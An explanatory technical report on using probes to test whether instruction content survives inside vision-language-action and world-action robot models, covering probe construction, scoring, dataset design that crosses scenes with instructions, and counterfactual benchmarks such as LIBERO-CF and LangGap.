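# Testing with probes whether an instruction's meaning survives from perception to action in embodied models

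## What does it mean for an instruction to survive inside a robot model?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images, the state of a robot's joints and a written instruction to robot movements. In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) also require that a VLA build on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. World action models (WAMs), a newer family, usually build on a video generator and learn to predict future images as well as actions. In both families, one set of weights is supposed to do many different jobs, and the instruction specifies which job a person wants now.

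A robot model processes a typed instruction through dozens of layers of arithmetic before the arm moves. The instruction's content could be lost along the way, or it could remain to the end without affecting the movement. An instruction survives in a weak sense if its content is still present in the model's internal numbers, and in a strong sense if the movement depends on that content. Researchers test for the weak sense with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a chosen piece of information from those numbers, but they need other tools to test for the strong sense.

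### From the sentence to the gripper

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the instruction "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" to test robot models. In one of their simulated scenes, the table holds ketchup, barbecue sauce, salad dressing, alphabet soup, cream cheese and milk.

OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, is the easiest model to follow. Moo Jin Kim, Karl Pertsch and colleagues introduced it in *OpenVLA* (2024). A tokenizer splits the instruction into word pieces (tokens), and each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers. Two pretrained vision encoders each turn the camera image into 256 vectors, one per patch (a count given in a later paper on the same model, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). The model joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector maps the result into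 the same space as the word vectors. The patches and words then form a single sequence of tokens.

This row enters the backbone, the pretrained vision-language part of a VLA. OpenVLA's backbone is built around Llama 2, a language model with 32 layers. In each layer, attention lets tokens draw information from other tokens in the row, so information from the image patches and the instruction can mix. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, and in OpenVLA it has 4,096 numbers. If the request for milk survives at layer 20, it must be somewhere in that layer's activations.

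The model outputs seven action tokens, which together give a small change in the gripper's position and orientation and a command to open or close it. Kim and colleagues divided the usual range of each of these seven quantities into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least used entries in Llama's vocabulary with the bins. OpenVLA therefore produces a movement the way a language model produces the next word. The robot executes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the computation starts again, about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card. Each pass starts from one image and the instruction, so the model has to carry the word "milk" from input to action every time.

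Other models share the beginning of this route but differ in how it ends. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds an action expert, a separate part that turns the backbone's activations into movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a backbone of about two billion parameters and an expert of 300 million. The expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a chunk of 50 future actions. Its tokens attend to the backbone's tokens, but no backbone token attends to the expert's, so a probe on the backbone cannot pick up anything that the expert computed.

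π0.5 also has an extra stop on the way. Given a broad command such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a short subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate", and then acts on the subtask. Black and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities,

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ),

where o is what the robot observes, ℓ the command, ℓ̂ the subtask and a the chunk of actions. The command ℓ does not appear in the factor for the actions. If the subtask names the wrong object, the instruction has already gone astray, and a person can see that by reading the text, without any probe.

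NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots, takes its vision-language activations from the backbone's 12th layer. The developers found that using a middle layer instead of the final one made inference faster and robots more successful. A second network, a diffusion transformer, draws on those activations through cross-attention, in which one set of tokens takes information from a separate set. The diffusion transformer refines noise into 16 actions in four steps. It receives nothing from later backbone layers, so anything the instruction contributes must be available by the 12th. The newer GR00T N1.7, which Jiang and colleagues tested, keeps the two-part design but has a different backbone and a 32-layer diffusion transformer.

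Language enters WAMs by a different route. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) characterises them as models that couple predicting the future world with generating executable actions. A tutorial, *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), distinguishes four ways of using the predicted images. Some models generate the future outright and then work out the actions that would lead to it. Some pass only a video predictor's internal features to the component that generates actions, some generate video and actions jointly, and some predict the future only as an extra training task.

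Fast-WAM (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) belongs to the last group. It combines the video generator Wan2.2 with a one-billion-parameter action expert. It predicts future frames during training but skips this step when the robot runs. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it succeeded in 91.8% of trials, about the same as variants that generated future frames before acting (90.6% and 91.3%). Without video prediction during training, its success rate fell to 83.8%. So a WAM can follow an instruction to pick up the milk without first generating video of the robot doing it.

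In Fast-WAM, the instruction passes through a separate text encoder, T5, which turns it into vectors without access to the image. All the tokens in the video and action parts then draw on those vectors by cross-attention. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that WAMs built on Wan use cross-attention to inject language into the visual tokens, whereas in many VLAs words and image patches compete for attention within one sequence. This difference changes where to look for a surviving instruction. In OpenVLA or π0.5, the word tokens pass through the backbone and can take up information about the scene. In Fast-WAM, the T5 vector for "milk" is the same whatever is on the table, so finding "milk" there doesn't show that the model has connected the instruction to the scene. Evidence of that has to come from the visual or action tokens.

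### What a probe looks for

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model, runs it on many pairs of image and instruction, and records the activations at a chosen place. The researcher labels each recording and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation, then tests the classifier on recordings not used in training. If it beats the relevant controls, the information is decodable at that place. The classifier is often linear, so it computes only weighted sums and has little capacity to work out the answer itself.

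What a probe can show depends on the label it is trained to predict. A goal probe predicts what the current instruction asks for, such as the object to pick up. A world-state probe predicts facts about the scene, such as whether the milk is on the table or which object is to its left. An action probe predicts what the arm is doing or will do next, such as whether it is about to move towards the ketchup.

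Goal, world-state and action probes are easy to confuse, but changing one word of the instruction separates them. If "milk" replaces "ketchup" while the image and the robot's joint positions stay the same, the correct answer for the goal probe changes to "milk". The world-state probe's answer stays the same because nothing on the table has moved. The action probe's answer is whichever object the arm then moves toward, which may still be the ketchup.

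Jiang and colleagues trained one probe to name the target in the current instruction and another to identify the scene, whose label stays the same under all six instructions paired with it. If the recordings include only successful runs, a high score can't distinguish a goal probe from an action probe, because the arm always approaches the object that the instruction names.

### Why success at the task cannot settle the matter

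It may seem odd to go to this trouble. If the robot puts the milk in the basket, surely the instruction got through.

The trouble comes from how the robots learn and how people test them. Much of the evidence comes from *LIBERO* (Bo Liu, Yifeng Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated tabletop benchmark for studying how knowledge carries over from one manipulation task to another. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. LIBERO-Spatial varies where things are, so the instruction has to identify a bowl by its position. LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot should move. LIBERO-Goal varies the task while the table stays the same, and LIBERO-Long has tasks that take several steps.

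In LIBERO-Object each of the ten scenes has its own original target. The scene with the ketchup, the barbecue sauce and the milk came with the ketchup task in training, every time. Now consider what training rewards. VLAs typically learn by imitation, which means adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the demonstrated action a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. If every scene comes with exactly one instruction, then ℓ is a function of o, and

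p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o).

The best predictor that sees the instruction is no better than the best one that doesn't, so a model that recognises the scene and replays the matching movement can do as well as one that uses the instruction. Neither the training data nor a test on the same scenes can show which of the two a model has learned to do. A model's scene prior is the behaviour it has learned to expect from a scene, whatever the instruction.

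When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random template-generated sentence like "there is a lamp near the whale and a trophy on the floor", π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of LIBERO-Object trials, compared with 98.2% with the proper instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, where the image does not reveal the task, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The model depended on language much more on LIBERO-Goal, although its scores with proper instructions were nearly identical on the two benchmarks.

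Better tests of behaviour exist. Black and colleagues put five objects in front of π0.5 and placed the requested one further away than the rest, so that a robot unable to interpret the command would pick correctly only about 20% of the time. Ji and colleagues addressed the problem through the training data instead, using scenes that contain, for example, a red cup and a green cup, with demonstrations of grasping each under its own instruction. The image alone no longer predicts the action, so training penalises a model that ignores the instruction.

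A good behavioural test can show that a robot took the ketchup when someone asked for milk, but not where the model went wrong. The request may have been lost in the first layers, or it may have reached the action expert, where the scene prior overrode it. These failures need different fixes, and telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

### Earlier probes of embodied models

Researchers probed embodied agents well before VLAs existed, but they mostly looked for information other than the agent's goal. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained agents to explore a simulated room full of coloured objects. Some of the agents were also trained to predict what they would see next. A separate network received the agent's internal state and a question, such as what colour the chair near the table was, and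 learned to produce the answer. Das and colleagues blocked the training signal from passing back into the agent, so the agent could not learn from the questions. They concluded that the predictive agents had encoded facts about objects and their spatial relations. The agents were given no instructions, so they had no verbal goal to probe for.

*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows commands such as "go to the grey key". At test time, the "blindfolded" model received the starting layout, the command and the actions so far, but never the current layout. A probe still recovered the agent's current position with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for a model with random weights. The probe did less well on object types over the whole grid, with a mean average precision of 64.4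 out of 100. Repeating the starting layout scores 82.2, since most objects never move. Training with instructions made the layouts easier to reconstruct, but the probes reconstructed the state of the world rather than the command.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. They ran the model on LIBERO-Spatial, kept five successful episodes for each of the ten tasks, and trained two linear probes on each of 33 sets of activations: the initial embeddings and the output of every layer. The world-state probe predicted relations such as "the bowl is on the plate", and the action probe predicted whether the gripper holds an object and which object it should move towards. Accuracy exceeded 0.90 in most layers. They had expected world state to show up in earlier layers and action in later ones, but found no such order.

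Lu and colleagues reasonably blame the data. Only the two black bowls change place between tasks, the robot always picks up one of them, and the destination is always the plate. The scoring was also generous, because they dropped only the labels that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames and did not balance the rest. A probe that always answers "false" would therefore score 95% on a relation that holds in 5% of frames. And because every episode was a success, the object to move towards was always the object that the instruction asked for. The study shows that states of the task are readable from OpenVLA in familiar scenes, but it cannot show that they come from the instruction.

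Lu and colleagues fed the decoded states live into DIARC, a rule-based system for robot reasoning, so that an operator could compare them with the camera image and the software could catch contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer. Zhong and colleagues argue that VLA research has concentrated on capability and needs to pay more attention to safety. Monitoring of this kind is an obvious place to start, and a display of the robot's current goal would be a natural next feature.

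Assuming that a robot will follow an instruction because a probe can decode it would also be risky. People tend to change an instruction when the usual action has become wrong, perhaps because the pan is hot today or the bottle that normally goes on the tray has been recalled. The operator needs to know whether the robot is following the new command or repeating the usual action. Jiang and colleagues decoded the requested object almost perfectly from models that, in most trials, went for the old one. In those trials, a monitor built on such a probe would show, for example, "milk" while the gripper closed on the ketchup.

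## How is a goal probe built?

A goal probe needs only a frozen model, a small classifier and a set of labelled recordings, called the probing dataset. Its score depends on all three, and also on the model's training data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires knowing what else could have produced the same score. Most of the work in building a goal probe therefore goes into choices that seem routine, such as which activations to record and what to count as a correct answer.

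### Where and when to record

The model's weights stay frozen while the probe is fitted. Otherwise, a high score could reflect what the model learned during fitting rather than what it already contained. A piece of code called a hook copies activations as the model computes them. Ji and colleagues checked that their hooks didn't change the model's predictions by predicting the same actions with and without them, and the results were identical.

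Linear probes take little compute to train, so the usual practice is to fit a separate one at every layer. Relying on a single layer is risky. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, on the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions. The layers most sensitive to the instruction were mainly early cross-attention layers in GR00T N1.7, but the earliest layers and a few later ones in π0.5. Patching measures a layer's influence on the output, not whether a probe can decode the instruction from it, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a layer chosen for one model will suit another.

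A layer performs several computations in sequence, and a probe can go between any two of them. Ji and colleagues studied OpenWAM, which builds on Wan2.2, like Fast-WAM, and has 30 layers, or blocks. In each block, the image tokens first exchange information with one another (self-attention), then take in information from the text (cross-attention), and finally pass separately through a small feed-forward network. The block adds the result of each operation to a running total called the residual stream.

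They recorded at nine sites in every block:

- the query, key and value vectors that self-attention computes for each token;
- the outputs of self-attention and of cross-attention;
- the update that the feed-forward network adds;
- the residual stream after each of the three operations.

Each of the 30 blocks has nine sites, which gives 270 places to probe. The instruction can reach the tokens of the current camera image only through cross-attention, and five of the nine sites in the first block come before that happens. A goal probe at those five sites must score at chance, so they provide a check on the procedure.

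The instruction normally stays the same throughout a run, so a goal label is valid at any moment. Jiang et al. and Ji et al. both recorded at the start of the run, before the arm had moved. This keeps the probe from inferring the goal from an arm already moving toward its target.

Other labels force a different choice. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, probed π0.5 for how far a task had advanced. For a successful demonstration that lasts T steps, their label at step t is

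ζ_t = 1 − t/T,

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They needed recordings from every time step, and they used 300 demonstrations of six tasks. On the same recordings, a goal label would stay flat from beginning to end.

Models that refine noise into actions run the same layers several times for each chunk of movement, so activations can vary between refinement steps as well as over the course of a task. Some tokens are unaffected. No backbone token in π0.5 attends to the action expert, so the words' activations are the same at all ten refinement steps. The current-frame tokens in OpenWAM attend to neither future frames nor actions, so Ji and colleagues could record only the first of ten steps.

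For action tokens, the step matters. Jiang and colleagues followed one successful run of each of four models and read out the half-finished action predictions under different instructions. The gap between instructions generally widened towards the later steps. In Motus, another WAM, Ji and colleagues replaced the cross-attention output with the output from a different instruction. Replacing it at only the first of 20 steps moved the predicted actions 95% of the way towards those for the other instruction, compared with 13% when it was replaced at the remaining 19 steps. This comparison used only four cases. The two findings are consistent if the instruction enters early and its effect then accumulates. In that case, a probe on early action tokens could miss a goal that is clear a few steps later.

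### A probe on the words

The activations at one layer form a table with one row per token. A linear classifier takes a single vector of fixed length, but instructions vary in length, so a researcher can either average the rows or treat each row as a separate example. Jiang and colleagues averaged the rows, and Ji and colleagues kept them separate. The two designs also use different tokens, so this report calls them the word probe and the patch probe.

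For the word probe, Jiang and colleagues ran the frozen model once for every pairing of scene and instruction. At each layer they took the activations h_i of the instruction's word tokens, left out padding, and averaged them:

h̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ_{i∈T} h_i,

where T is the set of word tokens. The result is a vector of D numbers, D being the width of the model at that layer.

Next they standardised each of the D numbers. With μ_d and σ_d as the mean and standard deviation of number d across recordings, and ε as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

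h̃_d = (h̄_d − μ_d) / (σ_d + ε).

Without standardization, a number that ranges over hundreds would count for more than one that ranges over fractions, regardless of what they encode. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training recordings only, so that the test data do not leak into the preparation. Ji and colleagues did this, but Jiang and colleagues do not specify which recordings they used.

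The fitting itself is ridge regression. Let X be the matrix of standardised vectors, one row for each of N recordings. Let Y be the matrix of answers, with one column for each of C possible objects, where each row has a 1 in the column of the instructed object and 0 elsewhere. The probe consists of a weight matrix W and an offset b that minimise

‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error, summed over all recordings and objects. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Once X and Y are centred on their means, the exact solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. For a new recording, the probe computes a score for each of the C objects and predicts the one with the highest score. If "milk" gets 0.71, "ketchup" 0.22 and the rest less, the probe predicts milk.

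Jiang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose λ from values between 0.001 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. For each value, they divided the training recordings into five parts, fitted the probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored it on every part. They then refitted the probe with the best-scoring λ and tested it on recordings not used in the fitting, because choosing λ by the final test score would inflate that score.

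The simulated set is small, with ten scenes and six possible targets in each, for a total of 60 conditions. Each of ten different objects is the instructed target in exactly six conditions, so always naming the same object gives 10% accuracy, as does guessing at random.

A 10% baseline is slightly too low, because each scene allows only six of the ten objects as targets. A probe that decoded only the scene, and nothing of the instruction, could reach one in six, or 16.7%. Jiang and colleagues' scene probe, which uses the same vectors, shows that the scene can be decoded from the words' activations. Their real-world set avoids this problem because its six scenes share the same six objects. This makes 36 conditions, and chance is 16.7% whether or not the probe can decode the scene.

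For ten objects, the probe has 10 × D weights and ten offsets. Jiang and colleagues do not give D, but at OpenVLA's width of 4,096 the probe would have 40,970 adjustable numbers, fitted to fewer than 60 examples. With so many more weights than examples, countless settings of W would typically fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty selects one of them. The test is also coarse. Jiang and colleagues do not say how many conditions they held out, but if it were a fifth, the test set would have 12, and one mistake would lower accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

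A separate word probe was fitted for each layer of both models, before and after fine-tuning, and for both simulated and real scenes.

### A probe on the picture

The word probe tests whether the request for milk is still present in the words' activations, while the patch probe of Ji and colleagues tests whether the model has linked that request to the right carton on the table.

OpenWAM divides its main camera image, 256 by 320 pixels, into a grid of 8 by 10 patches. Each of the 80 patches has its own token, and each token's activation x_i has 3,072 numbers. The probe computes one score per patch,

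z_i = wᵀx_i + b,

and classifies the patch as part of the instructed object if z_i is positive. That makes 3,073 adjustable numbers for each of the 270 sites.

The labels come from the simulator's record of which object each pixel belongs to. Ji and colleagues assigned each patch to the candidate object that covers most of it. The label is 1 if the instruction refers to that object and 0 if it refers to another. Patches that contain only background get no label. In a scene with a red and a green cup, changing the instruction from one cup to the other swaps the labels of the two cups' patches without changing the image.

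The patch probe is more demanding than it looks because it uses a single w for all patches, scenes and instructions. The word probe has a separate column of weights for every object, so it can succeed by learning ten unrelated patterns, one for "milk", one for "ketchup" and so on. The patch probe can succeed only if the model marks the requested object in roughly the same way whether that object is a white shoe, a metal bowl or the leftmost scanner. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has a general marker for the requested object. A low score is harder to interpret, since a model might mark shoes in one way and bowls in another, and a single w would miss both.

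To fit the probe, Ji and colleagues minimised

Σ_i α_i · BCE(z_i, y_i) + ½‖w‖²,

where y_i is the label and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, which grows as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The factor α_i sets how much each patch counts:

α_i = (N/2) · ω_i / Σ_{j: y_j = y_i} ω_j.

Here N is the number of labelled patches and ω_i is the fraction of patch i that its object covers. The formula gives the two classes equal total weight. Within a class, a patch filled by a cup counts for more than one that contains only the cup's rim. Many patches are only partly covered, with an average coverage of 39%.

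The penalty has the same untuned strength at all 270 sites, equivalent to C = 1 in standard logistic regression. Jiang and colleagues instead tuned it separately for every layer, which gives each layer's probe the best chance of being accurate. Fixing the penalty gives up a little accuracy but makes the comparison between layers fairer, since no site can look better merely because its penalty suited it.

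The probing dataset has 515 instructions for 256 simulated scenes. Each instruction has about 14 labelled patches, which gives roughly 7,200 examples for 3,073 weights, far more examples per weight than the word probe has.

Holding out data takes care because recordings from the same scene are near-duplicates. A probe trained on one instruction for a scene and tested on another can benefit from having seen the scene. Ji and colleagues therefore kept all instructions for a scene, and all scenes with the same arrangement of objects, in the same one of five folds. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how vision-language models judge hazards on construction sites, likewise keeps both images of each of its 355 test pairs in the same fold. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they kept a scene's six conditions together.

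### What counts as a good score

The word probe can be scored by accuracy, the share of held-out conditions in which it predicts the instructed object. Accuracy is enough because the ten objects appear equally often, so guessing without using the input would score only about 10%.

Plain accuracy would be a misleading way to score a probe on patches. An average instruction in Ji and colleagues' data has about 7 patches on the target, 7 on other candidate objects and 66 on the background. A classifier that labels every patch "not the target" would be right on about 73 of those 80 patches (Ji and colleagues give the exact accuracy as 91.1%) without ever finding the target. Even a classifier with some skill could get most of its score by distinguishing objects from the tabletop, which requires no knowledge of the instruction.

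This is why they dropped the background from the main measure and scored the two kinds of object patch separately. Target recall (TR) is the share of the instructed object's patches that the probe accepts. Other-object rejection (OR) is the share of the other candidates' patches that it turns down. Both shares weight each patch by its coverage ω. The final score, which they call bi-directional accuracy, is the average:

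BA = ½(TR + OR).

They compute BA for each instruction, then average over the instructions for a scene, and then over scenes. The middle average is what fixes the chance level at exactly 50%. Take a scene with two candidates, A and B, as 254 of the 256 scenes are, and a classifier whose output does not depend on the instruction. Say it accepts a share p of A's patches and a share q of B's. When the instruction names A, TR is p and OR is 1 − q. When it names B, TR is q and OR is 1 − p. The average over both instructions is

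½ · [½(p + 1 − q) + ½(q + 1 − p)] = ½,

whatever p and q are. A detector that accepts every object gets 50%. So does one that always picks the ketchup, with a perfect score when someone asks for ketchup and zero when someone asks for milk. That second case matters a great deal here, since a model with a strong scene prior may well mark its habitual object in every run. Scored on the original instruction alone, such a marker would look like flawless grounding.

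Ji and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that a pure object detector scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0. They also report TR and OR side by side. Both rise if a probe gets better at separating the objects, but if it only outputs yes more often, TR rises and OR falls. They excluded one scene because only one of its candidates was visible to the main camera.

The best of a model's 270 probe scores will look good partly by luck, so Ji and colleagues fixed their tests in advance and summarised each model by its mean over all 270 sites. To compare two versions of OpenWAM site by site, they used permutation tests, which repeatedly swap the two versions' scores at random to see how large a difference chance alone produces. They then applied a correction so that, among the sites where they report a difference, at most 5% are expected to be false alarms.

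### What averaging can hide

Averaging over word tokens, as the word probe does, hides which word holds the information. The request might be stored in the token for "milk", or the model might have copied it to "basket" or to the last word of the sentence, and the average would look much the same. Averaging can also lose word order. Before the first layer, ignoring positional information, "put the milk on the ketchup" and "put the ketchup on the milk" have identical averages. Jiang and colleagues' instructions differ in only one slot, so word order isn't a problem for them, but it would be for a probe of more complicated goals.

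Averaging over image patches is worse, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the model marks the instructed object by adding the same vector m to each of its patches, which is close to how Ji and colleagues model it. Suppose also that the milk and the ketchup cover seven patches each. If v̄ is the average of all 80 activations without any marker, the average under "milk" is

v̄ + 7m/80,

and under "ketchup" it is exactly the same. The model has marked the right object perfectly in both cases, and a probe on the average scores at chance. If the objects differ in size, a trace of the instruction remains, but only because one object has more patches than the other. A researcher who averaged over the picture might conclude that the goal had never reached it.

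Averaging over action tokens can also discard information the robot needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a small number of active features and then rebuild it. They put the rebuilt activations back into the model and ran the robot. It succeeded in 81% of trials when they treated each of π0.5's 50 action tokens separately, but in only 3% when they used the average of the tokens. The averaged version had lost the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, even though its R², the usual measure of fit, was above 0.95.

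This experiment did not use probes, and its result varies with the model. Averaging made almost no difference to SmolVLA, a small VLA (67.2% against 66.4%), and it raised the success rate of another VLA, X-VLA, from 51% to 80%. In OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, the collapse disappeared when Grant and colleagues changed how they wrote the rebuilt activations back. So averaging is not always harmful, but a good fit to an average does not guarantee that the average kept the information that matters.

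Averaging over time steps can also hide differences. A probe that is always right in the first half of a run and at the 10% chance level in the second half has an overall accuracy of 55%, the same as a probe that is right 55% of the time throughout. The first pattern suggests that the goal disappears midway, and the second that it is faint from start to finish. Scoring each time step separately would distinguish them. Jiang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both recorded only the opening moment, which removes the ambiguity but leaves the rest of the run unexamined. The image changes as the arm moves in and covers part of the table, so a goal that was readable at the start may not be when the gripper closes.

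## How are scenes and instructions paired so that only the instruction reveals the goal?

Ordinary robot datasets tend to pair each scene with a single task, as LIBERO-Object does. If one scene always comes with a request for ketchup, a goal probe that recognises the scene will score as well as one that reads out the request.

Training a model without instructions shows how far the scene alone determines the task. *LangForce* (2026) describes such a test on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Averaged over 24 tasks, a model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of trials and a model trained with instructions in 47.8%, so the instructions added only about three percentage points.

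*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead deleted the instruction from models already trained with instructions. Across the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, π0.5 in 51.7%, and its predecessor π0 in 18.5%. π0 may have scored low because it relies more on language, or because an empty instruction is so unlike its training data that it disrupts the movement. Retraining without language, as in *LangForce*, avoids that ambiguity.

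On LIBERO-Goal, all three models fell to about 10% or less. Its ten tasks share one table, so a robot that ignores the instruction can get at most about one task in ten right. That makes LIBERO-Goal a good test of whether language matters, but a poor dataset for a goal probe, because with only one table we can't tell whether the probe has found a general signal for a goal or one specific to that table. A probing dataset needs several goals for each scene and several scenes for each goal.

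### Crossing scenes with targets

The table below shows three LIBERO-Object scenes, first as they appear in the original demonstrations and then as Jiang and colleagues used them for probing.

| Scene | Target in the original demonstrations | Targets in the crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| A | ketchup | ketchup, barbecue sauce, salad dressing, alphabet soup, cream cheese, milk |
| B | salad dressing | salad dressing, ketchup, alphabet soup, cream cheese, milk, tomato sauce |
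| C | milk | milk, cream cheese, tomato sauce, butter, orange juice, chocolate pudding |

In the original data, knowing either the scene or the target is enough to identify the other. In the crossed set, milk is a target in all three scenes and each scene has six targets, so recognising the scene no longer reveals the target.

In each of the ten scenes, Jiang and colleagues fixed the arrangement of the objects and the robot's starting state, then filled the gap in "pick up the ... and place it in the basket" with each of six objects on the table. All six are visible and within reach, and the training data include demonstrations with each of the ten objects.

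Crossing scenes with instructions adds little work to probing because the robot never has to carry out the task. Sixty pairs of scene and instruction need sixty passes through the model and no new demonstrations.

The scene still gives something away, because each table holds only six of the ten objects, and information theory gives the size of the leak. Picking out one of ten equally likely targets takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In the original data the scene supplies all 3.32. In the crossed set the scene narrows ten candidates to six, which supplies

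log₂ 10 − log₂ 6 = 0.74 bits.

In the real-world set, where every scene contains the same six objects, the scene supplies nothing.

Crossing scenes with instructions allows two comparisons. If the activations differ between "milk" and "ketchup" in scene A, the difference must come from the words, because everything else is identical. If a probe fitted on scenes A and B also detects the request for milk in scene C, the signal isn't specific to one scene. However, crossing doesn't separate an instruction's meaning from its wording. With a single sentence template, each target corresponds to exactly one sentence, so a probe might only be recognising that sentence.

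### RoboTwin-IF and its minimal pairs

Scenes of groceries are easy to cross with instructions because each item has its own name. Crossing is harder when instructions describe objects. Replacing the red mug in a scene with another red object may leave two red things on the table, or the new object may be impossible to grasp. Either problem makes the goal label wrong or meaningless.

Ji and colleagues built RoboTwin-IF, a dataset for a simulated two-armed robot, to avoid such accidents. In each scene, the robot can achieve any of several goals from the same starting state. Two instructions for one scene form a minimal pair if they differ in exactly one respect, such as color in "grasp and lift the white shoe" and "grasp and lift the brown shoe". Other pairs differ, for example, in where something is, where it should go or which arm should move.

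Ji and colleagues first listed every requirement a scene must satisfy, such as that the description must fit only one object and that the arm must be able to grasp it. A solver then searched for complete sets of objects that met all the requirements, rather than filling a template one slot at a time, and found about 92 million. The researchers kept at most 2,048 for each type of scene. Another solver arranged the objects on the table, using the same layout for all of a scene's goals so that the arrangement can't reveal which goal the instruction will name.

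A scripted robot then attempted the tasks in simulation. After each attempt, the software ran the success test for every goal in the scene, requested or not. An attempt that met two goals counted as ambiguous. Objects that the goal didn't mention could shift by at most 4 millimetres and 3 degrees, so that a sloppy movement could not pass. Ji and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of three attempts achieved the intended goal and no other. This left 68,214 tasks with 203,148 demonstrations, or about 469 hours of movement.

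The probing dataset of 515 instructions and 256 scenes is a small selection from this corpus. The scenes cover ten ways of referring to an object, such as by colour, material, size or position relative to a landmark, with 25 or 26 scenes for each. All instructions for a scene share the first frame of one demonstration, and Ji and colleagues checked pixel by pixel that the images were identical.

Jiang and colleagues' probing dataset has few scenes with many targets each, and every target recurs in six scenes. Ji and colleagues' dataset has many scenes, usually with two candidates each, and a particular object, such as a white shoe, may appear in only one scene. That works for the patch probe, whose label is only "requested" or "not requested", but it would not work for a word probe, which has to learn each object separately.

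### What the counterfactual benchmarks vary

Three benchmarks from 2026 test behaviour by pairing scenes with counterfactual instructions. A researcher could record activations on the same pairs, so the benchmarks' design matters for probing too.

Fang and colleagues created LIBERO-CF by assigning new tasks to LIBERO layouts. Its 50 tasks fall into four suites. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that target objects previously used only as background, CF-Object has ten with a different object to move, CF-Long has ten longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 with objects absent from fine-tuning. For each trial, Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the original task. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the original one in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. Recording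 both matters because a low success rate alone could equally come from a clumsy robot.

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) keeps the initial scene identical and varies one part of the instruction at a time. It adds 59 tasks to 40 original LIBERO tasks. The new tasks change the object (38 tasks), the destination (13), the description that distinguishes one bowl from another (5), or the action, which becomes opening a drawer (3). π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks. On the new tasks, it succeeded in 29.3% of trials with changed objects, 11.0% with changed descriptions, 31.7% with drawer opening, and none of the 260 with changed destinations.

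The design of LangGap also limits what a model can score without language. Suppose a scene has k tasks and no single run can complete two of them. A policy that ignores the instruction performs task j with some probability q_j, whatever anyone asks for. Its average success over the k instructions is

(q₁ + q₂ + ... + q_k) / k ≤ 1/k,

because the probabilities add up to at most 1. A policy that always repeats the original task reaches this ceiling overall but scores zero on every added task. Zero out of 260 is therefore the result to expect from a strong scene prior, and a policy that picked among the available tasks at random would normally do better.

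*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates its own scenes from 1,757 objects instead of reusing LIBERO's. Each scene has at least two feasible goals, only one of which matches the instruction. The distractors differ from the target in whatever the instruction mentions. If it names a category, five objects from other categories surround the target. If it names an attribute such as colour, the two distractors belong to the target's category, so recognising that an object is a mug isn't enough to identify the target.

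Zhao and colleagues also kept 100 scenes fixed and changed the instruction to request a different object on the table. π0.5 reached the requested object in 74% of scenes under the original instruction and 72% under the changed one. But the same model usually went for the wrong object in LIBERO-CF. The most likely explanation for the difference is the fine-tuning data, because InstructMove's training scenes had several candidates and each object appeared about equally often. The robots, scenes and scoring also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

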